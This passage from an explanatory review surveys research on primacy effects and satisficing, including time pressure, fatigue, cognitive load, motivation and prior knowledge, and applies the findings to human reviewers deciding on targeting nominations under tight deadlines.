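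Top-down readers' selections departed from a strict item-by-item search in about 8 percent of cases with simple sums and about 42 percent with complicated ones, which suggests that they were skipping complicated options. In a third experiment, 21 students chose from lists of 20 sums that ranged from one operation to nine, and many of them worked from the simple sums to the complicated ones as well as from top to bottom. Caplin and Dean report that top-down readers were more likely than simple-first readers to miss a short, valuable sum at the end of the list, but less likely to miss a long one near the beginning. Complexity therefore has two opposing effects on primacy: it lowers the threshold for accepting an option, which favors options near the top, but it also encourages people to look for easier options, which may be anywhere in the list.

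### A two-minute limit

The students in the second experiment did worse than those in the first, but they had a time limit as well as different incentives. To separate the two, Caplin and colleagues gave 29 students the ordinary task with a limit of two minutes a round, and paid nothing for a round in which the student failed to submit an answer in time. The average failure rate across the six types of list was 39.5 percent, compared with 33.7 percent without a limit and 43.6 percent in the experiment with recorded choices. (The 33.7 percent is lower than the 38 percent given earlier because it counts each type of list equally, whereas the 38 percent counts each round equally.)

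The time limit raised failures by about 6 points, a modest effect from a small experiment. Students would miss more of the best options whether they settled for less or ran out of time, so we cannot tell from the failure rate which was responsible. The two-minute limit was also much longer than the reviewer's eighteen seconds.

### Later tests

De Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, controlled the reading order instead of inferring it. They recruited 621 people online and showed them a default option worth 6 points at the top of the screen. The other 1, 10, 15 or 20 options were hidden sums, which participants uncovered one at a time in a set order by pressing a button. They could stop at any point and take any option they had uncovered.

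In the main version of the experiment, people kept the default when the list contained something better 9 percent of the time with one alternative, and 38, 41 and 44 percent of the time with 10, 15 and 20 alternatives. Half of the increase came from people who started looking and stopped before they reached a better option. Most of the rest came from people who uncovered a better option and kept the default anyway, perhaps because they got the sum wrong or never worked it out. The further down the list the first better option was, the more likely people were to miss it.

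Unlike Caplin and colleagues, de Lara and Dean found evidence that standards drop during a search. When two people held equally good options, the one who had already uncovered more was more likely to stop, as expected if each look is more tiring than the last. If the threshold falls, a reader may reject the first option, tire of looking, and go back to it, a possibility the formula leaves out. Discouragement had a similar effect. When participants did not know whether a list was generally good or bad, a run of poor options made them more likely to give up and keep the default.

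*Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) provides evidence from outside the laboratory, using about 227 million endgame moves that experienced chess players made on the website Lichess. Computers have solved endgames with six or fewer pieces, so the researchers knew which moves were winning. They tested how often players chose the other winning moves when one became harder to evaluate, for instance because the win took longer to force. If players compare all the moves, they should choose the others less often, because they will overrate the confusing move more often. If they take the first satisfactory move, they should choose the others more often, because they will sometimes fail to see that the confusing move is good and keep looking. Players chose the others more often, including in games with long time limits. Salant and Spenkuch could reject full comparison for more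 than 80 percent of players with at least 1,000 recorded decisions.

So people satisfice even when they are skilled, care about the result and have time to think. Chess moves are not presented in a list, however, so the study supports the stopping rule but does not measure primacy.

Difficulty can also matter by making judgments noisier. In Salant and Spenkuch's model, complexity does this without changing the threshold, so players reject good moves more often and accept bad ones more often. Consistent with this, players in the data chose winning moves less often, and losing moves more often, as the moves became more complex. On a list, noisier judgment would reduce the top position's advantage if the options were mostly good and increase it if they were mostly bad, because a bad option at the top would be more likely to be accepted by mistake.

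Not all the evidence favours a threshold. In the lecture slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) looked at the online stores people visited in the week before they bought a book. A satisficer should be more likely to stop after seeing a low price, but price had no detectable effect on whether people went on to another store. Some also bought from a store other than the last one they visited. This looks more like deciding in advance how many stores to check and then buying from the best of them, although Dean warns that the data had little power to detect an effect. De Lara and Dean could rule out such a plan in their own experiment, because the value of the best option so far affected when people stopped.

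A reader who plans to read a fixed number of options does not favor the first of them. If the plan is to read three, the reader gives each of the first three an equal chance on its merits and never considers the fourth.

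## Time pressure

Most survey data on speed come from people who hurry because they want to be finished. A reviewer in a targeting cell with eighteen seconds for each nomination hurries because of a deadline, so experiments that impose deadlines are better evidence about these reviewers.

The difference matters because people who choose to go fast differ from slower people in other ways. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, studied 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel who answered 54 questions at their own pace. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, and the average respondent sped on 15 of the 54. Of the quarter who sped most in the first half of the questionnaire, 65 percent were also in the top quarter in the second half. More than 40 percent of respondents under 35 were in the top quarter both times, compared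 with fewer than 5 percent of those aged 65 and over.

If fast respondents show stronger primacy effects, the cause could be their age or their boredom with questionnaires. Some respondents answer quickly because they already know what they think. Order should have little influence on them, so counting them as hasty would understate the effect of haste.

To find out whether time pressure itself strengthens primacy, a researcher has to randomly assign both the deadline and the order of the options, then compare the primacy effect with and without the deadline. If about half of participants choose the option in question, it takes 1,600 participants for a 5-point primacy effect to be two standard errors from zero, and 6,400 for a 5-point difference between two primacy effects to be that far from zero.

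### Freezing on early evidence

The classic experiments with imposed deadlines come from social psychology and concern the order of evidence. Arie Kruglanski explained their results by a need for closure, the wish to reach a firm answer and stop thinking. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) treats this need as both a lasting trait and a state that situations can bring on. The need makes people want an answer soon and want to keep it once they have it, tendencies Kruglanski calls "seizing" and "freezing" in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004). A deadline strengthens both by making an early answer more useful, and fatigue can do the same by making further thought unpleasant.

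Someone who freezes on an early judgment may still read all the evidence, unlike someone who stops early. For example, a reviewer may decide within the first few lines of a file on an intercepted phone call that the caller is a courier. They may then read the rest of the file, including a line saying that the phone changed hands a month ago, but give that line too little weight because they have already decided.

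In a typical primacy experiment, everyone gets the same favourable and unfavourable facts about a person, and chance decides which facts come first. Kruglanski and Freund's *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983) reports three experiments on first impressions, ethnic stereotyping and numerical estimates. Participants were 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in total. Some were put under time pressure, and some were led to expect that others would evaluate their judgments. The primacy effect in first impressions was stronger under time pressure and weaker among people who expected to be evaluated.

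Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen (1985) reported three more experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*. In one, primacy was again stronger under time pressure, and weaker when a mistake could harm the person being judged. In the other two, primacy was stronger when participants gave a single overall judgment than when they judged the person on several dimensions. An approve-or-reject decision is also a single overall judgment. Heaton and Kruglanski (1991) also found more primacy under time pressure, among 58 people who judged a job candidate.

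These results agree with one another, but the samples are small. Dividing 58 people by order and by deadline leaves 14 or 15 in each group. With groups that small, the result is two standard errors from zero only if the deadline widens the gap between the two orders by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment of this size can reach significance only by overestimating it. Kruglanski's book gives the direction of these results but not their size, and he co-authored every replication it cites.

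More recent research has cast doubt on the size of the primacy effect in impressions, even without a deadline. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, revisited the old demonstrations with lists of traits in different orders. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed and quotes Sullivan's finding of a "small primacy effect". *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* used film of real behaviour instead of lists of adjectives. It found no primacy effect when 1,395 people judged 200 others in ten situations. Neither finding rules out a strong effect under a deadline. But if early information has little influence on people who can take their time, the claim that it strongly influences people who cannot rests almost entirely on the small experiments.

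### Unwilling or unable to reconsider

A deadline may make people want to stop thinking, or it may simply leave them without the time and attention to take in what comes later. Kruglanski's account depends on the wish to stop, and some evidence for it comes from experiments without a deadline, where wanting a firm answer can still shorten a search. In 1987, Mayseless and Kruglanski asked people to identify digits that flashed too faintly to see clearly, and let them look as many times as they liked. People who had heard that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions looked the fewest times, and those who could earn extra credit for accuracy looked the most.

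There is also evidence that deadlines reduce people's ability to process information. *Two routes to closure* (Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek, 2014) describes earlier work in which Roets and colleagues concluded that time pressure affects both motivation and mental capacity. It also describes an experiment on reasoning about social relations, in which a time limit impaired the processing of late information more than encouraging people to value quick answers did. Late evidence can therefore lose influence under a deadline even if people have not frozen on the early evidence.

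Time pressure can sometimes improve performance. Kossowska and colleagues asked students to name the colour in which a word appeared when the word might be the name of a different colour. They told some students that the session had a maximum time and others that it had a minimum. The students with a maximum answered more than 100 milliseconds faster, with no detectable loss of accuracy. When the researchers pooled these students with others they had encouraged to value speed, a conflicting word delayed the hurried students by 123 milliseconds and the rest by 166. Hurrying seems to have helped students ignore distracting information, which is useful in a colour test but less so when the information they ignore is the one fact that contradicts the rest of a file.

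The remedy also depends on whether people under a deadline are unwilling or unable to reconsider. Making them answer for their mistakes should help if they are unwilling, as it did in Kruglanski's experiments, but only more time or a shorter file will help if they are unable. Kruglanski and Freund expected deadlines to matter more among people who feared evaluation. That is plausible, since people who aren't worried about being wrong would make little use of extra time. It also implies that a deadline can remove some of the care that accountability produces.

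### Do deadlines keep people near their starting point?

In their experiment on numerical estimates, Kruglanski and Freund studied anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the number a person starts from. Participants judged the chances of compound events. For example, if a plan has seven steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 48 percent, but people tend to start from 90 and not come down far enough. Time pressure increased this error, which Kruglanski regards as another case of freezing.

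In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deadlines on anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either half or twice the true length. Some had two minutes for 30 rivers and the rest had no limit. The limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. The high hints raised estimates by an average of 1,629 kilometres under the limit and 1,507 kilometres without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

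In the fourth study, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a cat can run, some with a limit of seven seconds per question. Those with the limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the others. Anchoring was strong in both groups but no stronger under the deadline. The researchers had excluded 52 people who missed the limit at least once, so the comparison left out those who struggled most with the pressure. The other two studies are less informative because the hints did not produce ordinary anchoring. In one, which used a sliding scale instead of typed numbers, a high hint even lowered the estimates.

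The 1983 result on primacy could still be right, because making an estimate about a river is a different task from forming an impression. But the explanation for that result was also meant to cover anchoring, and the larger studies did not support it there.

### People who choose to hurry

Research on list order has mostly compared fast respondents with slow ones. Malhotra (2008) randomized the order of answers in a web survey of American adults and recorded how long each person took to complete it. Among people with little education, the fastest showed the most primacy, but only on unipolar rating scales, which run from none of a quality to a lot of it. The study shows who was susceptible to order, but it doesn't show that speed made them so, because speed was not randomized. The result is also more likely to be a fluke because it appeared in only one group and on one type of scale.

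Keusch and Yan (2018), in *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, looked for the same pattern among 502 members of an Austrian web panel. Respondents used a six-point scale to rate how well 10 to 12 descriptions, such as "modern" or "trustworthy", applied to each of two brand logos and three advertisements. The scale ran from "totally applies" to "does not apply at all" for a random half of respondents and in the opposite order for the rest.

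All 55 ratings leaned towards the end of the scale that came first. For one brand, 68 percent of respondents put "trustworthy" on the "does not apply" half of the scale when that end came first, and 32.5 percent did when it came last. The gaps ranged from 14 to 36 percentage points, and many were larger than the biggest effects on Krosnick and Alwin's card of child qualities.

Keusch and Yan took their cutoff of 300 milliseconds per word from Zhang and Conrad, which gives 369 seconds for their 1,230-word questionnaire. They added five seconds for each of the five brands, because respondents had to look at pictures, and one second for each of the 43 screens, for a total of 437 seconds. They classified anyone who finished faster than that as a speeder. About 8 percent of respondents were speeders, or roughly 40 people, with perhaps 20 on each version of the scale.

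The speeders favored the start of the scale more, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the five brands. With a stricter cutoff of 250 milliseconds, it was significant for all five, although that left only about 15 speeders. Speed seems to be associated with primacy on these scales.

But everyone else showed clear effects too. Suppose the average effect is 25 points and the effect among speeders is 60. Speeders are 8 percent of the sample, so they would contribute only about 5 of the 25 points, and the effect among the other 92 percent would still be about 22. Haste can't be the main reason the answers depended on the direction of the scale.

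Age and education did not change the size of the primacy effect either, although satisficing theory predicts that they should. Speed and education interacted significantly for only one brand, and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Speeders with a high school degree were more susceptible than speeders without one. This conflicts with Malhotra's result, but 40 speeders are too few to settle the matter.

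Keusch and Yan's rival explanation is that respondents anchor on the start of the scale. They begin at the first point, move along until the answer seems about right, and stop a little too soon. Respondents who take the question seriously could do this as easily as those who don't, which would explain why the effect is so widespread. Anchoring would also explain the primacy in scales that interviewers read aloud.

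Anchoring explains the speeders less well. If they leaned further towards the start because they had less time to move away from it, a deadline should strengthen anchoring, but Röseler and colleagues found that it did not. Perhaps speeders cared less, and this affected both their speed and their answers. In that case, more time would not have changed much.

This kind of anchoring could not occur in a queue, because a person can adjust along a scale towards their opinion but not from one file to the next. Unordered lists are more like a queue, and Keusch and Yan cite several studies in which speeders showed more primacy on such lists. In those studies too, people chose their own pace.

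A good reader with a settled opinion can fall below the 300-millisecond cutoff without being careless. The cutoff corresponds to 200 words a minute, and Zhang and Conrad note that students typically read for comprehension at about 300 words a minute, or 200 milliseconds a word. But some of the people below the cutoff clearly are careless. Zhang and Conrad's persistent speeders gave the same rating to every item in 1.9 of eight grids, compared with 1.0 for other people. Identical ratings are a sign of strong satisficing, so these may not be the people whom order affects most.

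### Three seconds to choose a snack

In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues imposed a much tighter deadline of three seconds per choice. They asked 41 hungry students at the California Institute of Technology to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then choose one snack from each of 75 screens. Each screen showed 4, 9 or 16 snacks in random positions. A beep sounded after two seconds, and students could lose $3 for being late. At the end they got to eat the snack they had picked on a randomly selected screen. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

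In the table, the quality of a choice is 0 percent if the student picked a snack of average value for that screen and 100 percent if they picked the best one.

| Snacks on the screen | Average number looked at | Chose the best of those looked at | Would have done so by guessing | Quality of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 30% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 20% | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 18% | 50% |

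The students were good at choosing among the snacks they saw, even in three seconds. But they saw only about a third of the snacks on the largest screens, and they were only slightly more likely than chance to look at snacks they liked more than average. On screens with 16 snacks, they looked at the one they liked best 43 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent on screens with four.

Position strongly influenced where students looked. On the larger screens, 95 percent of first looks went to the centre, and students also returned there more often. They chose the middle snack of nine about 60 percent more often than an average snack, and the four central snacks of 16 about 25 percent more often. The quality of the choice was higher when a student's favourites happened to be in the places where that student looked most. It was 91 percent for the quarter of screens where the favourites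 were best placed and 30 percent for the quarter where they were worst placed.

The favoured place was the centre rather than the top, so this is not primacy in the usual sense. Before each set of snacks appeared, students had to stare at a cross in the centre of the screen for two seconds, so the snacks closest to where their eyes started had the advantage. Readers of a ranked queue normally start at the top, so the same process would favour the top.

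The results also go against a simple version of satisficing, in which students take the first snack that is good enough. Students following that rule would almost always have stopped looking as soon as they found a snack they liked very much. Instead, the probability of stopping after any particular snack rose gradually with how much they liked it and never exceeded 50 percent, even in the first two seconds. In the model that fitted best, students became more likely to stop as time passed and as the best snack they had seen so far got better, and they then chose the best one they remembered.

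Students chose the best snack 83 percent of the time when it was the last new one they had looked at, but only 38 percent of the time when they had seen it four looks earlier. So although the deadline favored the places where people looked first, people also forgot, or could no longer find, good options they had seen early. On a list that people read from the top, losing track of early options would work against primacy.

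The experiment had no group without a deadline, so it cannot show how much of the position effect came from time pressure. Comparing screens of different sizes gives partial evidence. At their usual pace, students needed about 1.5 seconds to look at four snacks, which left them time to spare, but 3.2 seconds to look at nine, which was more than they had. The bias was small with four snacks and large with nine, as we would expect if running out of time caused it. But the nine-snack screens also had a snack directly under the starting cross, which would attract the first look whatever the time limit.

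Caplin and colleagues set a two-minute limit and measured how often students missed the best option. They did not measure whether the limit increased the advantage of the top of the list, so their study does not isolate the effect of a deadline on primacy either.

### A limit on the list or on each case

The snack choosers had one time limit for the whole screen, and the options that lost out were those they never looked at. A reviewer with an hour for two hundred nominations is in the same position if they can decide how long to spend on each. At thirty seconds a file, they would review 120 and never reach the last eighty. This would strongly favor the top of the queue if nominations need a reviewer's approval to go ahead, but it would favor the bottom if they go ahead unless a reviewer objects.

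Showing each file for eighteen seconds would remove that problem, since every nomination would get the same time. But the order of evidence within each file would then affect what the reviewer reads. Eighteen seconds is enough to read 60 words at 300 milliseconds a word, or 90 at a typical student's speed, with no time left to think. If the file is 300 words long and the change of phone owner is on the last line, the reviewer will not reach it without skipping ahead.

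## Cognitive load, fatigue and low motivation

A reviewer who has enough time for every file may still be tired, distracted or bored. Any of these could make people stop thinking sooner and so strengthen primacy. The evidence on fatigue mostly supports this, but the evidence on motivation is mixed. In some experiments, the people who thought hardest showed the most primacy.

### Tired from the start or tired along the way

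Satisficers keep looking as long as another look seems worth the effort. Fatigue makes each look more effortful, and so does cognitive load, meaning demands on attention and working memory that compete with the judgment at hand. In the example with sums of money, doubling the effort doubled the chance that a person would take the first option.

That calculation assumes that every option takes the same effort to judge. People who tire as they read behave differently. The table compares three readers of a ten-option list, who all take the first acceptable option and never go back.

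| Reader | Chance that an option is acceptable | Takes the 1st | Takes the 4th | Takes the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh throughout | 10% for every option | 10% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Tired from the start | 20% for every option | 20% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Tires along the way | 10% for the first, rising by 5 points with each option | 10% | 15.3% | 1.9% |

Readers who are tired from the start choose the first option twice as often as fresh readers. Readers who tire along the way choose it no more often than fresh readers do, and they choose the third and fourth options most often. Both kinds of fatigue make readers less likely to choose options at the bottom of the list.

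A reviewer who has to rule on every nomination can still stop reading each file partway through, and a tired reviewer would then rely more on whatever comes first in the file.

### Students after an examination

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied students who were tired after a long final examination. When these students formed impressions of a person, the information they received first influenced them more than it influenced students who were not tired. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, calls the difference marked but gives no figure for it. People who have just sat an examination may also be worried about their grade or want to go home, and either could make them think for less time.

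The difference between tired and rested students disappeared when the researchers made them accountable for their impressions. This suggests that tired students could still take late information into account when they had a reason to. The result fits Kruglanski's view that fatigue makes thinking unpleasant, which raises the need for closure, and that accountability lowers that need. Webster and colleagues also discuss the possibility that fatigue uses up mental capacity. The accountability result does not rule this out, because a tired person may be able to make an extra effort for the few minutes an experiment lasts, whereas a reviewer would have to sustain it for a whole shift.

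The idea that mental work uses up a limited resource has its own problems. Polman and Vohs (2016) mention it as the presumed reason people make less ethical decisions as the day goes on, but Wright et al. describe recent "crises" in research on its best-known version, the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory of self-control. Kruglanski's explanation requires only that thinking feels like more effort to people who are tired, so it does not depend on Baumeister's theory.

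### Further down a long ballot

Making many decisions in a row may be tiring in itself, an effect economists call choice fatigue. It is hard to study with ordinary lists because the decisions at the end usually differ from those at the beginning. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, avoided this problem with a natural experiment. The number of local issues on an American ballot varies from place to place, so voters reach the same contest after different numbers of earlier decisions.

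Voters who had made more decisions before reaching a contest were more likely to abstain or to use shortcuts, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would have been 8 percent lower and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. The comparison holds the contest constant, but ballots were not randomly assigned, so places with many local issues could differ from others in ways that also affect voting.

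*The effects of choice context on decision-making*, an earlier paper by Nicholson, found that moving a proposition ten positions down the ballot raised the "no" vote by 1.3 percentage points and the share of voters who left it blank by 0.7 points. With an effect of that size, a proposition that would have passed with 46 percent of voters saying yes, 44 percent saying no and 10 percent leaving it blank would fail ten positions lower, with 44 percent saying yes and 45.3 percent saying no.

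A ballot has an order of contests and, within each contest, an order of candidates. Choice fatigue strengthens primacy among the candidates in later contests. It also pushes the results of later contests towards the default outcome. For a proposition, the default is no change, so a proposition does better near the top of the ballot. In a queue of nominations where approval is the easier response, fatigue could instead make reviewers approve more of those near the bottom.

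Consumer research also suggests that people rely more on defaults as they make more choices. Polman and Vohs describe car buyers who chose features such as interior colour, exterior colour and wheel size, and accepted more defaults towards the end of the process. A default is not necessarily the first option listed, so this shows a growing preference for the easy choice rather than a primacy effect.

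Having more options within a single decision can also add to the load. In *Less is more*, Cunow, Desposato and colleagues ran a survey experiment in which some people chose among many candidates and others among a few. Those with many candidates learned less about them, voted more often based on meaningless cues and made more errors. Being first on the list is one such cue, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

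### Noise and second tasks

The most direct test of cognitive load would work like the deadline test but replace the time limit with a second task, such as remembering an eight-digit number. The experiments on need for closure come close, but their participants judged a single case, and some of the experiments used noise instead of a second task.

In one of these, published by Kruglanski, Webster and Klem in 1993, participants read about a lawsuit between an airline and a lumber company and then discussed the verdict with a partner, who was working for the researchers and always took the opposite side. Half of the participants had also received a legal analysis, which gave them a fairly firm opinion before the discussion. For some participants, a noisy computer printer ran throughout.

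Printer noise made participants with the legal analysis harder to persuade, but made those without it easier to persuade and quicker to give up the argument. People under load seem to adopt the first clear answer and then hold on to it. If a file opens with a page of vague background, the first clear answer may come in the middle, and load would then give the middle more influence than the beginning.

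Kruglanski also discusses a 1988 study of correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their personality or opinions and underestimate the pressure of the situation. In the classic demonstration of this bias, participants read an essay whose writer had been assigned a side, and they still assumed that the writer partly believed it. In the 1988 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reduced people's mental capacity while they judged someone else's behaviour, and the bias was much stronger in those people. One explanation is that the obvious interpretation comes to mind first and correcting it takes effort. If so, load could produce primacy in a similar way, by preventing people from correcting their first judgment.

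As with deadlines, it is hard to tell whether load makes people less able to think or less willing to. Kruglanski argues that reduced capacity makes thinking harder work and so raises the need for closure, which would make load a motivational problem as well. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) found that noise, like time pressure, reduced both effort and performance, whereas a naturally high need for closure did not reduce both. The paper's explanation is that noise also uses up mental resources.

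### Dull tasks and accountability

In 1993, Webster varied motivation more directly by changing how attractive a task seemed. Participants had to judge someone's real opinion from a speech against student exchange programmes. Some expected to watch a comedy video afterwards, which made the judging task look dull by comparison. Others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics, which made the task look appealing. Compared with a control group, correspondence bias was stronger among participants expecting the comedy and weaker among those expecting the lecture.

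In a third study, Webster made the opposite explanation come to mind first by suggesting that people in experiments often write what they think the experimenter wants. Participants also saw a survey of the writer's opinions. If the writer disagreed with the essay, participants attributed it mainly to the experimenter's influence, however dull or appealing they found the task. If the writer agreed with the essay, that agreement explained it well enough, yet participants who found the task dull still relied on the experimenter's influence more than others did. Bored people therefore relied on whichever explanation occurred to them first, rather than favouring personality in particular.

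Accountability can reduce primacy effects by giving people a reason to keep thinking. In an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 1983, participants judged a murder defendant's guilt after reading the trial evidence, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. People who did not expect to justify their judgment gave more weight to whatever came first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify it showed no primacy effect, but those who found out only after reading still did.

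Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found a similar pattern in a task that did not involve order. Participants saw a person's answers to 16 personality questionnaire items and predicted that person's answers to others. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and had a better sense of how much to trust their predictions. Those who learned this only after seeing the answers did no better than participants who were not accountable.

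Accountability thus seems to improve how people take in evidence, but it is much less effective at correcting an impression that has already formed. A reviewer who opens a file expecting questions about it will probably read the last line more carefully. If a supervisor asks for a justification only after the reviewer has finished reading, the reviewer may just look for reasons to defend the first impression.

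### When more thought means more primacy

Studies of persuasion have found more primacy among people who cared more, the reverse of the results so far. In two experiments, Haugtvedt and Wegener (*Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, 1994) gave people two opposing messages about the same topic, varying the order of the messages and how much the topic mattered to the reader personally. The first message had more influence on people's final opinions when they thought a lot about the messages, and the second had more when they thought little.

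This may be because careful thought about the first message produces a strong opinion, which affects how the person reads the second. Someone who has worked out three good arguments for a new exam policy will notice the flaws in the arguments against it. A person who only skimmed the first message has no such opinion to defend, and the second message is fresher in memory.

In 2001, Richard Petty and colleagues showed that the effect of motivation on primacy depends on how the information is divided up. They asked people to read arguments for and against an exam policy, and either grouped the arguments into labelled blocks or left them ungrouped. With labelled blocks, people who were motivated to think showed more primacy than people who were not, but without them the motivated people leaned more towards recency. Labelled blocks let a careful reader form an opinion before the other side appears,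 whereas an undivided series of arguments encourages the reader to keep revising.

This helps explain why the persuasion studies disagree with Kruglanski's and Tetlock's. Kruglanski's and Tetlock's studies presented a list of traits or a series of separate facts about a person, which resembled the undivided format, where motivation reduced primacy. The persuasion studies used two complete, opposing messages. These were closer to the labelled blocks, where motivation increased primacy.

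Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2016), in *Need for Closure Moderates the Break in the Message Effect*, doubt that careful thought is always the reason a break strengthens the effect of early information. They played 103 male students a radio story about a young woman who died in hospital after a doctor mistook her appendicitis for an inflammation of the ovaries. The second part explained why the mistake was understandable. Some students heard the two parts without a break, and others heard two minutes of music in between.

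The students who heard the music judged the doctor more harshly. Among those with a high need for closure, the break raised disapproval by 1.39 points on a 0 to 6 scale. Among those with a low need, it raised disapproval by 0.50 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Dolinski and colleagues conclude that people who want a quick answer settle on one during the break and then neglect information that contradicts it.

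The effect sizes deserve little weight, because the average effect for all the students was 1.38 points, almost the same as in the high group, when it should lie well between the two groups' effects. Every student also heard the accusation first, so the experiment measured the effect of the break, not of the order. Still, it suggests that a break can strengthen a first impression both in people who want to stop thinking and in people who enjoy thinking. A queue that shows a one-line summary of each nomination, and the full file only after a click, creates such a break.

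### Six rounds of the same questions

Answering the same questions month after month could strengthen primacy through fatigue and boredom, or weaken it as practice makes the questions easier. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* with members of a German online panel, who took part in six rounds of a survey. Two questions had randomly ordered answers. One asked whether the state or the individual should be responsible for providing housing, and the other asked whether most people can be trusted.

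The table shows the primacy effect, in percentage points, among the 271 people who answered both questions every month. The last row gives the results from the GESIS Panel, a survey of 4,298 people recruited at random from population registers.

| Round | Housing | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 21.4 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
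| GESIS Panel, one round | 15.9 | 6.5 |

The effect on the housing question was significant in every round. In the first round, 78 percent of respondents held the state responsible when that answer came first and 50 percent did when it came last. The effect was smaller in each later round, but only the fourth differed significantly from the first. In the last round, people who had seen the questions every month did not differ significantly from people who had seen them only once. The effect on the trust question was significant only in the fourth round and in the much larger GESIS Panel.

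Krosnick and Alwin suggest that reading a list once may remove most of the advantage of being at the top. On the housing question, people had already read the same two answers five times, and the first answer still gained 14 points. But the rounds were a month apart, so most people had probably forgotten the earlier readings.

Kraemer and colleagues then tested whether satisficing was weaker among able or motivated people. They measured ability by education and a three-question reasoning test, and motivation by how much people said they enjoyed demanding mental work. None of these made a significant difference, which adds to the awkward evidence on motivation from earlier surveys.

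This evidence against satisficing theory is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six question experiments in the test, those on housing and trust, concerned order. The other four measured how readily people agree with statements and how often they say "don't know". Krosnick links "don't know" answers to strong satisficing, not to the weak kind that produces primacy. Even with all 552 people in the analysis and both order questions, the difference in primacy between the more able and less able halves would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a difference of less than about 12 points would be hard to detect.

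The estimates are also imprecise. Kraemer and colleagues' statistical model puts the influence of question design, where zero means no influence, at about 0.8 for people who score 3 out of 7 on enjoyment of thinking and about 0.3 for those who score 6. This large drop is in the direction the theory predicts, but chance would produce one at least as large about 12 percent of the time. The estimated change with reasoning-test scores is close to zero, but it is so uncertain that the influence of design could vanish or double between the lowest score and the highest.

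### Which kind of motivation

Enjoying thought is only one of several kinds of motivation in these studies. An accountable person wants to avoid a mistake, a person with a high need for closure wants an answer, and someone for whom a topic is personally relevant may want a particular answer. These motives can affect primacy differently.

Kruglanski makes a similar distinction between wanting any firm answer and wanting a specific one. He predicts that people who want a specific answer will show more primacy when the early information is welcome, because they can stop there. When it is unwelcome, he expects them to keep looking. A parent who hears good news about a child at the start of a school meeting may pay little attention to the criticisms that follow, while one who hears the criticisms first will listen closely to the rest. Kruglanski knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction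 about primacy.

The effect of effort also depends on the task. Working harder usually makes people read further down a list of options, which helps the later ones. When they read evidence about one case, more effort can also lead them to build a stronger argument from the first part. A conscientious reviewer might therefore be more likely than a bored one to reach the bottom of the queue, but also more attached to a persuasive opening summary within each file. Someone who has been hunting for a particular commander for months may be very motivated and still stop at the first line that seems to identify him.

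## Weak prior knowledge

A person who already knows what they want only has to find it in the list. For example, a resident who has decided that the library needs money most will read down the council's form until they find the library and tick it. Its position changes how long this takes but not what they tick. A resident with no view has to form one while reading, and the early options influence it most.

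Knowledge should protect people from primacy effects, but only if it helps them choose an answer. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, describe a voter who has studied the presidential candidates carefully and found so many points for and against each that the candidates seem about equal. In the voting booth, that voter may choose the first name just to finish. So even very well-informed people can be influenced by order if they are torn.

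### Forty questions about the Supreme Court

Few people have settled views on the complex issues that come before the US Supreme Court. In *Asking about Complex Policies*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2025) asked 6,291 respondents for their opinions on 40 of these issues, in surveys spread over three years, and randomized the order of the answer options. The average primacy effect was 2.8 percentage points.

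The effect varied a great deal around that average, depending on how much respondents knew and how long the question was. The two factors reinforced each other, and the predicted effect for people with little knowledge who answered long questions was 17.4 points, more than six times the average. Krosnick's ratio implies this kind of interaction, with a long question as the difficult task and a lack of knowledge as low ability.

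The 17.4 points are a statistical model's prediction for the most susceptible combination, which can't be very common. The average effect was 2.8 points, so even if order affected nobody else, this combination would account for at most about one answer in six. Researchers also can't assign knowledge at random in a survey like this. People who know a lot about the Supreme Court probably also find it interesting, so some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may come from motivation.

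Neither the complexity of the question, as distinct from its length, nor the respondent's education made a detectable difference. Jessee and colleagues therefore advise pollsters to keep questions short rather than add words to simplify the language.

The result on complexity may help to explain why Holbrook and colleagues found that difficult wording strengthened order effects among people without a college education. Their score for difficult wording rose with the number of sentences, so much of the increase may have been due to length.

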